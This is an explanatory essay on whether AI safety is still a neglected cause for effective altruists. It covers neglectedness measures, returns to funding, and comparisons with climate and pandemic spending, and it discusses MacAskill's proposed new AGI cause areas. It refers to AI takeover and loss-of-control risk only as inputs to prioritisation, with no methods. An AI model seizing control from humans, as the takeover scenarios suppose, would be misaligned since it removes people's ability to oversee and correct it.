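# Whether AI Safety Is Still a Neglected Cause

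## What neglectedness means and how it is used to choose causes

Effective altruism is a movement and research programme whose members try to find out what helps others most with limited money and time, and then to do it. Much of their work is comparing causes, which are problem areas, such as malaria or pandemics, that donors and workers choose among. By the mid-2010s they had taken up AI safety, the technical and policy work that aims to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, chiefly from humans losing control of AI systems or misusing them. Part of the appeal was that hardly anyone else worked on it. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the funder Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority, citing its "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". AI safety has since become famous,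 which raises the question of whether it is still neglected.

Concern about AI safety has become more respectable since 2015, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng likened worry about an AI takeover to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Many of the most prominent people in AI now share the worry. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, also cites supportive statements from the Pope, Henry Kissinger and the King of England. Funding has grown too. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main funding partner alone. Yet 80,000 Hours still estimates that only about 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.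 Whether that counts as neglect depends on what the word means, and people use it in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

In the simplest sense, a problem is neglected when few people and little money go to it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses this sense, grading problems by annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion a year is spent on global health and under $100 million on fighting factory farming. The framework counts only direct effort, meaning work by people who set out to solve the problem. A company that makes its chatbot more reliable because customers want reliability may also be making AI safer, but that effort is indirect. 80,000 Hours accounts for indirect effort elsewhere, by assuming that extra direct work solves less of a problem when others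 are already solving much of it as a by-product.

People also call a problem neglected when it gets less than it deserves. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts roughly a hundred times the research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. Tuberculosis research therefore gets about a twelfth as much per death, which makes it neglected in this sense even though $800 million is not a trivial sum. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, makes a similar comparison in *Our approach to charity*, where it says that mental illness imposes twice the disease burden of HIV but receives a fiftieth of the development funding. 80,000 Hours makes this kind of argument when it compares its figure of 1,000 safety researchers with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies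 invest each year in more powerful AI. The investment figure is a rough stand-in for how much safety work the problem deserves, since the right amount of safety work may not grow in step with the money spent on building AI.

A third use concerns values. Suppose a donor cares about some outcome, such as less suffering among animals, ten times as much as society does. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that the donor should expect money spent on that outcome to do about ten times as much good, by the donor's own standards, as money spent on other things. On this argument, society's investments have diminishing returns, meaning that each added unit of resources achieves less than the one before, and society keeps shifting resources until the last dollar in each investment buys equal value by its standards. The same sum can then buy either a basket of ordinary goods or ten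 units of the favoured outcome, and society values the two equally. The donor values a single unit as much as the whole basket, so by buying ten units the donor gets ten baskets' worth of value for the price of one.

The argument can weaken as a cause gains followers. It depends on how far the donor's values differ from those of the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause but still finds it worth funding, rather than from those of the average person. As more people who share the donor's values start funding the cause, that gap can close even while the general public stays indifferent. The argument also applies only to opportunities that society almost takes up, since an option that no one else would consider may be either a bargain or worthless.

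A cause can be neglected in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose spending on AI safety rises tenfold while AI becomes ten times as dangerous. The field is then far less neglected in terms of total spending, but just as neglected relative to the danger. And if the new funders support safety because they want dependable products, while the original donors cared about future generations, the original donors' values may be nearly as rare among funders as before.

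### The formula

Donors and workers want to know their marginal impact, which is the good that one more dollar or person does, given what others already do. This differs from the average good done by a charity or a field, and people often confuse the two. The essay *Effective Altruism*, on the blog Thing of Things, describes an imaginary foundation that cures rare diseases in puppies. Its donors believe they are paying for medical research. But the foundation has enough cash to fund the research without them, so the next donation pays for one more professional puppy cuddler.

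Actual costs show the same gap. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites sources estimating that wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a child's life for about $300 in today's money. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. Vaccines still work as well as they did, but organisations such as Gavi, which funds vaccination in poor countries, have taken most of the cheap opportunities, so individual donors can no longer fund them.

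Estimating marginal impact directly is hard, especially for research and politics. The ITN framework, named for importance, tractability and neglectedness, is a way to build the estimate from parts. 80,000 Hours, which says "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability, defines each part as a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ percent of the problem solved
- tractability = percent of the problem solved ÷ percent increase in resources
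- neglectedness = percent increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness cancels "percent of the problem solved" and "percent increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. For example, if the world spends $100 million a year on a problem, an extra $1 million is a 1 percent increase. If that increase solves 0.1 percent of the problem, and solving 1 percent saves 1,000 lives, the extra $1 million saves 100 lives.

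Tractability was once a qualitative score. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* records the switch to defining it as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. The new definition made the product of the factors exact, but Oesterheld (2017) points out in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that factors defined so precisely are no longer the rules of thumb that people actually apply.

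### Why ten times the money should do a tenth as much good

The formula is true by definition and on its own implies nothing about crowded fields. For that, effective altruists usually add an assumption about the shape of returns. Let R be the resources that go to a problem and V the good they do, and suppose that

V = k ln R,

where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that rises by the same amount every time R doubles, and k is a constant that is larger for bigger and more solvable problems. Marginal value is the slope of this curve, which is k/R. If R is ten times as large, the next dollar does a tenth as much good. In the terms of the framework, a 1 percent increase in resources always adds about k/100, however large the field already is, so importance and tractability drop out of any comparison between a field's past and its present, and only neglectedness changes.

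If two problems are equal in size and difficulty, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $100 million, then with k set at 10,000 lives, saving one more life costs $1,000 in the smaller field and $10,000 in the larger. Doubling either budget saves about 6,900 lives, but this costs $10 million in the smaller field and $100 million in the larger. In this model, the average cost of saving a life is also a misleading guide to what the next dollar will do. As a field grows from $10 million to $100 million, the added money saves about 23,000 lives at an average of roughly $3,900 each. A donor who relied on that average would expect the next dollar to do more than twice as much good as it would.

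If marginal value falls more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of resources (R), multiplying resources by ten divides the value of the next dollar by about 3.2.

| How marginal value changes with R | Cost of one more life at $10 million | Cost of one more life at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/R (logarithmic returns) | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Falls as R to the power −0.5 | $1,000 | about $3,200 |
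| Does not fall (constant returns) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The choice of curve matters a good deal. With logarithmic returns, the crowded problem must be ten times as important or tractable to be worth the next dollar. With square-root returns, a little over three times is enough. With constant returns, the size of the field is irrelevant.

The logarithmic assumption also gives "less than it deserves" a definite meaning. A planner dividing a fixed budget would move money until k/R was equal everywhere, giving each problem resources in proportion to its k. If deaths are a fair proxy for k, the figures for cancer and tuberculosis imply that an extra research dollar does about twelve times as much good on tuberculosis as on cancer. Deaths are at best a proxy, because a disease can kill many people and still be hard to study.

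Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest theoretical case for expecting benefits to grow logarithmically with effort. It models a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so about as many take ten days as take a hundred or a thousand. It also assumes that harder problems bring no larger benefits and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If people solve the easiest problems first, each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before and yields about the same benefit, which makes the relationship logarithmic. The result still holds approximately when people choose the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort.

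The logarithmic approximation is less accurate when researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt tried a model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Logarithmic returns predict that marginal value halves as total resources go from 1,000 to 2,000 units, but in the model it fell by a factor of only about 1.4, as it would on the square-root curve. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, close to the logarithmic prediction. He doubts that the slower decline describes real fields, because it occurs when the model runs out of problems, and research usually opens up new ones. But he warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety was near its beginning when effective altruists adopted it. 80,000 Hours says returns may even increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an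 issue, so the first researchers in a new field may make the next ones more useful.

The spending that R should count depends on how long the results last. Bednets against malaria last about two years, so R should count spending within that period. A vaccine needs inventing only once, so 80,000 Hours would count everything ever spent on the research. Much AI safety research resembles the vaccine. Suppose a field spends $10 million a year for ten years and $100 million in the eleventh. Its annual budget has risen tenfold, but its cumulative spending has only doubled, from $100 million to $200 million. On the logarithmic assumption, the next dollar is then worth half as much as it was a year earlier, rather than the tenth that annual spending would imply.

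### How funders and advisers use it

80,000 Hours scores the three factors on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds the scores. It describes the results as rough. Its staff are reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, and they treat a gap of three or fewer as closer to a tie. Tenfold growth in a field lowers its score by two points, which would leave a clear lead for a cause that had been six points ahead but not for one that had been four points ahead. Scores also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole, and a crowded field may contain neglected problems, so "AI safety" and a narrow problem within it can receive quite different scores.

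Coefficient Giving applies the criteria more loosely. It says that a cause need not be neglected to receive its funding, and over the past decade it has come to give importance more weight relative to the other two criteria. Its fund against lead poisoning is still a clear example of using neglectedness to choose a cause. Lead causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, but philanthropists had been spending only $10–15 million annually on it. The fund paid out $42 million in its first year, more than tripling the previous rate of giving. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar then does less than a third as much good as before, because the cause has become less neglected.

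Researchers at Founders Pledge went further and redefined tractability as the percentage of a problem solved by an extra unit of resources, instead of by a percentage increase in resources. Under this definition, neglectedness is no longer a separate factor to multiply by, but one determinant of tractability, alongside political opposition, economic incentives and the amount of coordination a solution needs. On a graph of good done against resources, importance is the maximum height of the curve, neglectedness is the world's current position along it, and the other determinants set its shape.

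The procedure that goes with this picture has three steps. The researchers compare the size of each problem with the resources it receives, look at the remaining determinants, and judge whether those could overturn the initial ranking. Nuclear power, for instance, is much more neglected than renewable energy as a way to cut emissions, but arguably less popular at any level of funding. The method produces a coarse ordering rather than a total score. For AI safety, it has the advantage of considering two effects of publicity. Publicity that brings in more workers moves the field along the curve, but it may also reduce political opposition and make the curve steeper.

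People who accept most of this still disagree about AI safety, and they fall broadly into three camps. Some think the field is still badly neglected despite its fame. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". Others would direct the next person or dollar to AI problems that few people work on, or to causes outside AI. 80,000 Hours wants many more people in AI safety, but also asks whether some odder, less crowded issue is now where AI safety was in 2015. A third camp would give little weight to the field's size and ask directly what the next person or dollar could accomplish.

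## The case that AI safety is still neglected

In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control of advanced AI among the three most pressing problems. The other two, nearly tied with it, are engineered pandemics and the use of advanced AI by a small group to seize or entrench control. It ranks great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change lower. 80,000 Hours tells readers who switch careers that they could be "among the first 10,000 people" helping with the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving, which supplies a large share of the field's philanthropic money, thinks the field needs more of almost everything. Both organisations consider AI safety small relative to the size of the risk, other recognised problems and spending on more capable AI. 80,000 Hours adds that constant talk about AI makes this easy to miss.

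### The size of the risk

The guide cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent or more. A one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of everyone dying would save 80 million lives in expectation, before counting future generations. 80,000 Hours finds it plausible that 10,000 determined people could achieve this. That would be 8,000 lives each, perhaps 20 times as many as one person could save by donating to global health over a career.

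The figure of 8,000 is an average, and with logarithmic returns early recruits would save more. If the 10,000 joined a field of 1,000, the first would save about 33,000 lives in expectation and the last about 3,000. The estimate depends much more on the assumption that the 10,000 would cut the risk by one percentage point, for which 80,000 Hours offers little beyond its own judgment. By its figures, a career of donating saves about 400 lives, so the average recruit would save more by working in AI safety only if the 10,000 together cut the risk by more than 0.05 percentage points. That is a low bar for anyone who thinks the problem is hard but solvable. People may doubt that outsiders would achieve even that if they expect AI companies to solve the problem in the normal course of building their products, or if they think only a halt to AI development would help.

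Coefficient Giving argues that the danger is also growing. In 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 had reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. Coefficient Giving also cites a survey in which forecasters and specialists estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months, frontier models had some of those abilities.

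A field can grow and still be neglected if the danger it addresses grows too, but AI safety has grown fast. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and expects more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much. For the next dollar to do as much good as it did in 2024, the harm that safety work can prevent would need to have grown about as fast as the field's total funding. The forecast fivefold rise in epidemic risk is roughly the right size, but it is conditional and covers only one kind of risk.

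### Climate change and pandemics

80,000 Hours compares AI risk with two problems the world already takes seriously. It estimates that philanthropists spend $6–10 billion a year on climate change and about $1 billion on pandemic prevention.

The climate range is out of date. ClimateWorks, a foundation that tracks climate giving, estimated $7.8–12.8 billion for 2022 (Beasley, 2023, *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding*). Its later reports give $9.3–15.8 billion for 2023 (*Funding trends 2024*, 2024) and $11.7–18.4 billion for 2024 (*Funding trends 2026*, 2026). The higher figures help the case that AI safety is neglected, since they make its funding look smaller by comparison.

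Using the 2023 estimate, Coefficient Giving said that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies roughly $600 million for AI safety. Its own annual commitments to AI safety have since risen by more than $800 million. If climate giving and other donors' AI safety giving haven't changed since 2024, the ratio is now closer to 10. Some of the new commitments will fund several years of work, so the ratio of actual spending has probably fallen less.

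The guide also mentions $1.6 trillion of total climate finance, but comparing that with AI safety grants would be unfair. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) puts the total at $2 trillion for 2024. Households supplied $333 billion of it by buying things like electric cars and heat pumps. Commercial lenders and other financial firms supplied $572 billion, companies supplied $327 billion, and grants made up only $134 billion. Many of these buyers and lenders wanted a cheaper car or a good return, and the benefit to the climate was incidental.

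A matching count for AI would include companies' indirect effort, from making models more reliable to protecting them from theft. It might even include cyber-defence tools. OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from these, according to Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to the trade magazine R&D World. If a tenth of that went to safety in this loose sense, Anthropic would be spending about $2 billion a year, and five companies like it would spend about $10 billion.

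| Money counted | Climate change | AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $9–15 billion (2023) | about $0.6 billion (2024) | about 20 |
| Government and grant money | about $100 billion | about $1 billion | about 100 |
| All finance for climate, grants for AI | $1.6 trillion | about $1 billion | about 1,600 |
| All finance for both | $2 trillion | $10 billion (illustrative) | about 200 |

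80,000 Hours avoids the mismatched comparison in its spending chart, which uses the government and grant figures, leaves out commercial climate finance, and takes a deliberately high estimate for AI. Climate change still receives at least ten times as much as AI on any count that treats the two the same way.

Whether commercial safety work belongs in the count depends on what it prevents. Companies will pay for reliability that customers notice, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people, especially if that protection slows them down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites industry insiders who said the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share filing as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.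 So a broad count probably overstates how much work addresses loss of control, much as the $2 trillion figure overstates spending for the climate's sake.

The comparison with pandemics supports the case less, because the most useful pandemic work may well receive less money than AI safety. The world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and containing outbreaks, but 80,000 Hours thinks that under $10 billion of this addresses the worst cases, and that likely under $100 million goes to the measures that would help most. Its $1 billion figure for AI has not been narrowed in this way. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit as much to AI safety in a year as the guide reports for all pandemic philanthropy, while its biosecurity grants for 2026 had only just passed $150 million when it published its update.

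These ratios don't measure how much a problem ought to receive. Abraham and colleagues estimate that climate investment must reach at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, so a problem can attract $2 trillion and still fall far short. But if returns are logarithmic, climate change must be over 100 times as important and tractable to deserve the next dollar when the ratio is 100 to one, and over ten times when it is ten to one. 80,000 Hours uses the same reasoning to compare AI risk with global health. AI risk receives under 1 percent as much, which by itself would make extra work on it about 100 times as effective. The guide keeps 100 as its final estimate after allowing for the greater scale of AI risk, its lower tractability, and the tendency of such large differences to shrink on closer study.

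### Spending on more capable AI

The 80,000 Hours guide compares its figure of 1,000 safety researchers with the hundreds of billions of dollars companies invest in AI, but the gap depends heavily on whether both sides are measured in people or dollars. The guide also estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI, so there is at least one safety researcher for every ten of them. The ratio of safety spending to AI investment is closer to one to several hundred, because so much of the investment buys chips and data centres, and many of the chips are used to serve customers.

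In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, and his colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A year earlier, OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its existing computing power to the safety of superintelligent AI. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) recounts both and models how a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, starting from shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent.

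The ratio matters if safety has to keep pace with capability, as it does in Gan's model. Each month's danger rises with the AI's ability, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. AI speeds up its own development and goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, so safety knowledge that comes late prevents little of the danger. Progress in safety also depends on its share of computing power, so a company that doubles its safety research while doubling everything else learns no faster. On these assumptions, moving computing power from serving customers to safety, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The scenario assumes the 75 percent, and with a starting risk of 25 percent, the same policy cuts it to 14 percent.

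Even where safety must keep pace, a low ratio need not make the next safety dollar more valuable. Write R for safety spending and C for capability spending, and suppose that

risk = a − b ln(R/C),

where a and b are constants. Risk then falls by the same amount each time the ratio of safety to capability spending doubles; let that amount be five percentage points. If R is $1 billion and C rises from $100 billion to $200 billion, risk goes up by five points, and safety spending must double to undo the damage. But another $10 million for safety raises the ratio by 1 percent whether C is $100 billion or $200 billion, and in both cases it lowers risk by about 0.07 points. The marginal value of safety spending is b/R, in which C does not appear. It depends on how much safety work others already do.

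The ratio is more useful to a company or regulator that controls both budgets, or to a donor choosing between safety research and a campaign to slow AI down. In the example, cutting capability spending by 1 percent (at least $1 billion) reduces risk about as much as raising safety spending by 1 percent ($10 million).

If safety work achieves nothing until its funding reaches some fixed fraction of capability spending, then a tiny ratio between the two makes an extra dollar less likely to help, as well as leaving the world less safe. Capability spending can also change what safety researchers are able to do. Coefficient Giving says that newer models have given them useful tools, such as for checking mathematically that software behaves as intended, and that there are many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past. But faster progress may leave too little time for slow research to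 produce useful results. The argument from the ratio therefore needs an account of how capability spending affects the value of safety work, which the size of the gap does not provide.

### Fame and work

80,000 Hours argues in its guide that AI risks are neglected because the number of people "actually tackling these risks is surprisingly small", with only tens working directly on power concentration. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, has elsewhere put the number working on misalignment, the problem of AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, at "thousands rather than tens of thousands". His estimate is looser than the guide's, but still far below the millions of people the guide counts as working on climate change or global health.

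Funders see the same shortage in the applications they receive. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post by Coefficient Giving staff, suggests that no significant project is doing most of the work that would improve the outcome of advanced AI, mainly because promising applications never arrive. Its examples include policy work in important but overlooked countries and software to protect AI companies from theft and intrusion. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* adds that finding people to fill such gaps takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and that Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so staff could spend more time on this search.

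This is good evidence that publicity does not fill particular jobs, but weaker evidence that it has no effect, because Coefficient Giving also says AI progress has brought in more qualified researchers and made politicians more willing to act. The evidence also suggests that the field is shorter of founders, managers and grantmakers than of money. Coefficient Giving still wants new donors. It thinks their grants can be two to five times as cost-effective as its main partner's marginal grants, partly because some recipients need a particular kind of donor. A conservative policy group, for example, benefits from recognisably conservative backers.

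### The interests of those making the case

Both organisations benefit if people believe AI safety is neglected. 80,000 Hours recruits people into AI safety careers, and Coefficient Giving is looking for staff, founders, and donors who can give at least $250,000 a year. Coefficient Giving has also been 80,000 Hours' largest funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent organisations would be.

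They may still be right. Both came to AI from a wider search for the best causes, and an organisation that thinks a problem is neglected will naturally recruit people to work on it. The errors and choices that outsiders can check in the numbers do not consistently favour the case. The guide understates climate philanthropy, uses a high figure for AI spending and leaves commercial finance out of its chart. Readers have more reason to be cautious about judgments that only insiders can make, such as how much 10,000 people could reduce the risk, or how many of the unfilled projects are worth doing.

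## The case for moving effort elsewhere, within AI or outside it

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety now has its own institutions and momentum. He says some people in the movement think it did its job by noticing AI early and can now fade away, while others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill proposes that effective altruists take on the wider task of preparing society for AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert and at lower cost.

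MacAskill and people who favour the older causes both think AI safety should no longer be the default choice for the next recruit, but they disagree about where that recruit should go instead.

### Other AI problems

MacAskill counts five main causes in the movement today: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk, and "meta" work, which means building the movement itself. He would add eleven more, some of which overlap:

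- AI character, or how AI systems should behave and how far they should simply follow instructions
- AI welfare, the question whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and what people owe them if so
- economic and political rights for AI systems
- persuasion by AI, and the damage it may do to people's ability to find out what is true
- AI tools that help people reason, decide and coordinate
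- coups by people who control advanced AI
- the preservation of democracy
- gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles
- space governance, including who may use resources beyond Earth
- s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale
- macrostrategy, or research into which large developments matter most for the long-run future

Under his proposal, most effective altruists would stay in the existing causes, including AI safety. About 15 percent would work mainly on the new areas for now, rising to 30 percent or more over time, and at least half would see them as areas they might move into in a few years. The new areas would take up 30 percent or more of the movement's courses, and the transition to AGI would take up about half of its online debate.

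MacAskill first considers importance. He thinks that AI problems other than technical alignment and biological risk together matter at least as much as those two. For example, solving alignment would not remove the danger of a coup, because an AI that does exactly what its owners want could still help them seize a country. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 podcast *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)*, he also argues that improving the quality of the future deserves as much priority as preventing catastrophe.

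But the claim is about all eleven areas together, and a recruit joins only one. Suppose the eleven areas together are as important and tractable as alignment, and each accounts for an eleventh of that total. If 1,000 people work on alignment and 20 on each new area, then with logarithmic returns one more person in a new area does about 4.5 times as much good as one more in alignment. If 100 people already work on each new area, the advantage disappears. The argument therefore depends heavily on very few people working in each new area.

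MacAskill says many of the new areas are shorter of trained people than AI safety is. AI safety has MATS, a programme that trains new researchers, and many other fellowships, while the supply of trained people for many of the new areas is "almost nonexistent". Some employers pay starting technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares, for exciting, high-status work, whereas public campaigners earn much less and get more abuse. If one good applicant turns down a safety job like that, another will probably take it, so the first applicant may have little counterfactual impact, meaning that much the same work would have been done without them.

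The pay is ambiguous evidence, though. Companies offer that much because good researchers are scarce, and the next-best applicant may be much worse. Coefficient Giving's staff have found that AI safety is also short of founders, managers and grantmakers, and paying researchers more doesn't produce more of them. So this part of the argument is strongest for ordinary research jobs at AI companies.

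MacAskill also thinks effective altruists are unusually well suited to the new areas, because they care about problems in proportion to their size, change their minds readily and take strange ideas seriously. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called the rights and well-being of AI systems the most obvious example. Working on them takes an appetite for weird ideas and a deep concern about making ethical mistakes.

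He adds that colleagues have told him effective altruists are far more useful than other researchers within AI safety too, because they keep looking for what the field has missed. This complicates his case for moving them, because AI safety would lose more if they left. His case depends on their advantage being larger in the new areas than in AI safety, and he gives little evidence for comparing the two.

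One commenter who works on gradual disempowerment would not want to double the number of people in the new areas if the newcomers mostly judged actions by their consequences, because they might all miss the same things, such as how cultures change. According to another comment, almost no one else is doing the work, and effective altruists and a closely related online community once did nearly all the alignment research too.

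MacAskill concludes that an additional person is generally more valuable in the new areas than in technical safety or safety-related governance. He concedes that the new areas can use far fewer extra people well right now, so he expects most interested people to work on something else until there are organisations to hire them.

### Takeover, short timelines and unfinished work

If AI is very likely to seize control from humans, the quality of a world where it doesn't may look like a side issue. Toby Ord, another philosopher who helped start the movement, answered this objection with some arithmetic in the comments on MacAskill's essay. Let p be the chance of an AI takeover, and q the share of the future's value that other problems would destroy even without one. As a share of the best achievable future, the expected value is then

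V = (1 − p)(1 − q).

In Ord's example, p and q are both 90 percent, so V is 1 percent. Solving either problem completely raises V to 10 percent, but halving both p and q raises it to about 30 percent. MacAskill replied with a case harder for his own side, in which p is 90 percent and q is 50 percent.

| Change | Expected value V |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Halve the other losses | 7.5% |
| Halve takeover risk | 27.5% |
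| Halve takeover risk twice | 38.75% |
| Halve both | 41.25% |
| Eliminate takeover risk | 50% |

Eliminating takeover risk now beats halving both, but MacAskill thinks it would probably be harder, so he still favours a mixture of work.

The numbers support a mixture for a movement large enough to halve these risks, but they are less useful to one person choosing a job. If takeover risk is 90 percent, halving it adds 22.5 points to the starting 5 percent, while halving the other losses adds 2.5. The other losses would therefore have to be nine times as easy to halve before they deserved the first effort. A badly neglected problem might be that much easier, but someone has to show that it is. If takeover risk is 10 percent, the two gains are reversed, and halving the other losses adds nine times as much. People's estimates of takeover risk therefore matter more here than MacAskill's reply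 suggests, even though he reports that some people with much higher estimates than his agree with him to varying degrees.

Some people would put q close to zero rather than at 50 percent, because they expect an aligned superintelligence to solve whatever problems remain. Takeover would then be almost the only thing worth working on. MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours several reasons to doubt this. The people in charge of such an AI may have no interest in examining their values, or may examine them and still reach the wrong conclusions, and those who win total power are often the worst people to hold it.

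Another difficulty is that if AGI is three years away, there may be no time to build eleven new fields. MacAskill accepts that work in the new areas would help less in that case, though he thinks it would still help somewhat. He also thinks slower scenarios deserve a lot of weight, because they give a movement time to grow and people time to learn what works, whereas a very fast transition would be chaotic and hard to steer. He adds that a typical student recruit is 20 years old and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety. A student who joined when he wrote would start in 2028 at the earliest, too late to help if AGI comes very soon. Many of the new areas would still matter after it was too late to influence alignment.

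This is a fair point about students entering AI safety, but students entering the new areas will also need training, and many will have to wait for someone to create their jobs. If AGI comes very soon, both groups may arrive too late. The argument is stronger for experienced people, who could switch now.

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, thinks people probably can't solve all of these problems without pausing AI development for a long time, perhaps several decades. AI welfare may depend on understanding consciousness, and protecting people from AI persuasion may require philosophical progress that takes decades. He worries that people who build careers on partial solutions will become overconfident in them and make it harder to win support for a pause. MacAskill replied that expected progress matters more than complete solutions, and that extra time has diminishing returns. He argued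 that going from six months to a year would help at least as much as going from ten years to twenty, and would be much easier to achieve.

Dai answered that returns to time may increase at first if several problems all need solving. Suppose there are four independent problems, each with a 50 percent chance of being solved, and each decade of delay halves the chance of failing on each one. The chance of solving all four rises from 6 percent to 32 percent after one decade, 59 percent after two and 77 percent after three, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. This is a good reason to want a long pause, but a weaker reason to avoid working on the problems in the meantime, since progress on any of them raises the chance of solving all four. Dai's worry about overconfidence doesn't depend on how returns change over time, and a movement that keeps recruiting people to work on solutions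 would have to guard against it.

Nick Laing, another commenter, thinks a movement should build on what it has started, because ideas take years to produce results and most of the largest charities are over 50 years old. He listed recent achievements in the older causes, including $310 million that the charity evaluator GiveWell raised in a year from donors other than Coefficient Giving, and warned against moving people to new causes once they have built up skills and contacts. MacAskill replied that effective altruists should ask whether they are doing the most good, not just a lot of good, and that he doubts today's priorities will stay right while AI changes the world so fast. That answers Laing on how a movement should divide its effort, but MacAskill leaves individuals to decide whether to move, including a malaria specialist whose knowledge would be much less useful in space governance.

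### The case for global health and animal welfare

Causes outside AI are mostly not losing funding, although their supporters often say they are losing both money and talent. Under a 2026 post by Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, one commenter wrote that funding for non-AI projects had "dried up". Another replied that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it was already giving GiveWell for 2026. The money that Founders Pledge directs to charities had also risen, from $25 million in 2022 to $140 million in 2024. The first commenter then admitted overstating the point, but maintained that fellowships and grants for individuals were much harder to find than five years earlier.

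MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that giving to effective charities had also grown, probably by 40 or 50 percent in a year, to about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving supplies a large part of that money and also funds AI safety, so the total is a weaker measure of support for the older causes than GiveWell's budget is. More than 10,000 people have pledged 10 percent of their income through Giving What We Can, according to Wiblin, the interviewer. AI safety funding has grown faster, so the older causes may have a smaller share of a larger total.

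There is better evidence that people and attention have moved. MacAskill says AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups at universities. The commenter who complained about funding also finds the movement's conferences less useful, because so few people there work on anything related. Reardon thinks the organisations that guide effective altruists' careers have largely lost interest in the views of people who doubt that AI will transform the world. In *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) report that the vast majority of research on priorities now compares projects within a cause, so fewer researchers are checking whether the balance between causes is right. Some efforts run against this trend. In May 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities used the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to announce a fund that spreads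 donations across several causes.

Reardon shares some of this unease, but he is not asking people to leave AI. He calls the effort to build a professional AI safety field a worthwhile experiment, but objects that newcomers get the conclusion without the reasoning. He wants them to compare causes for themselves and work on whichever one they conclude is best.

The positive case for the older causes is that donors can see what they are getting, whereas nobody can run a trial to measure how much a safety researcher reduces the risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours says that the poorest people in the world are about 20 times worse off than someone on the American poverty line, and that there are proven ways to help them that even strong critics of aid endorse. By focusing on the most cost-effective of these, a person can have over 100 times as much impact as by working on social issues in a rich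 country.

Measurement also protects against a statistical bias called the optimizer's curse. Someone who estimates the value of many causes and picks the highest tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, and the roughest estimates have the most room for error. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies this to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards a typical value, with the least reliable estimates moving most.

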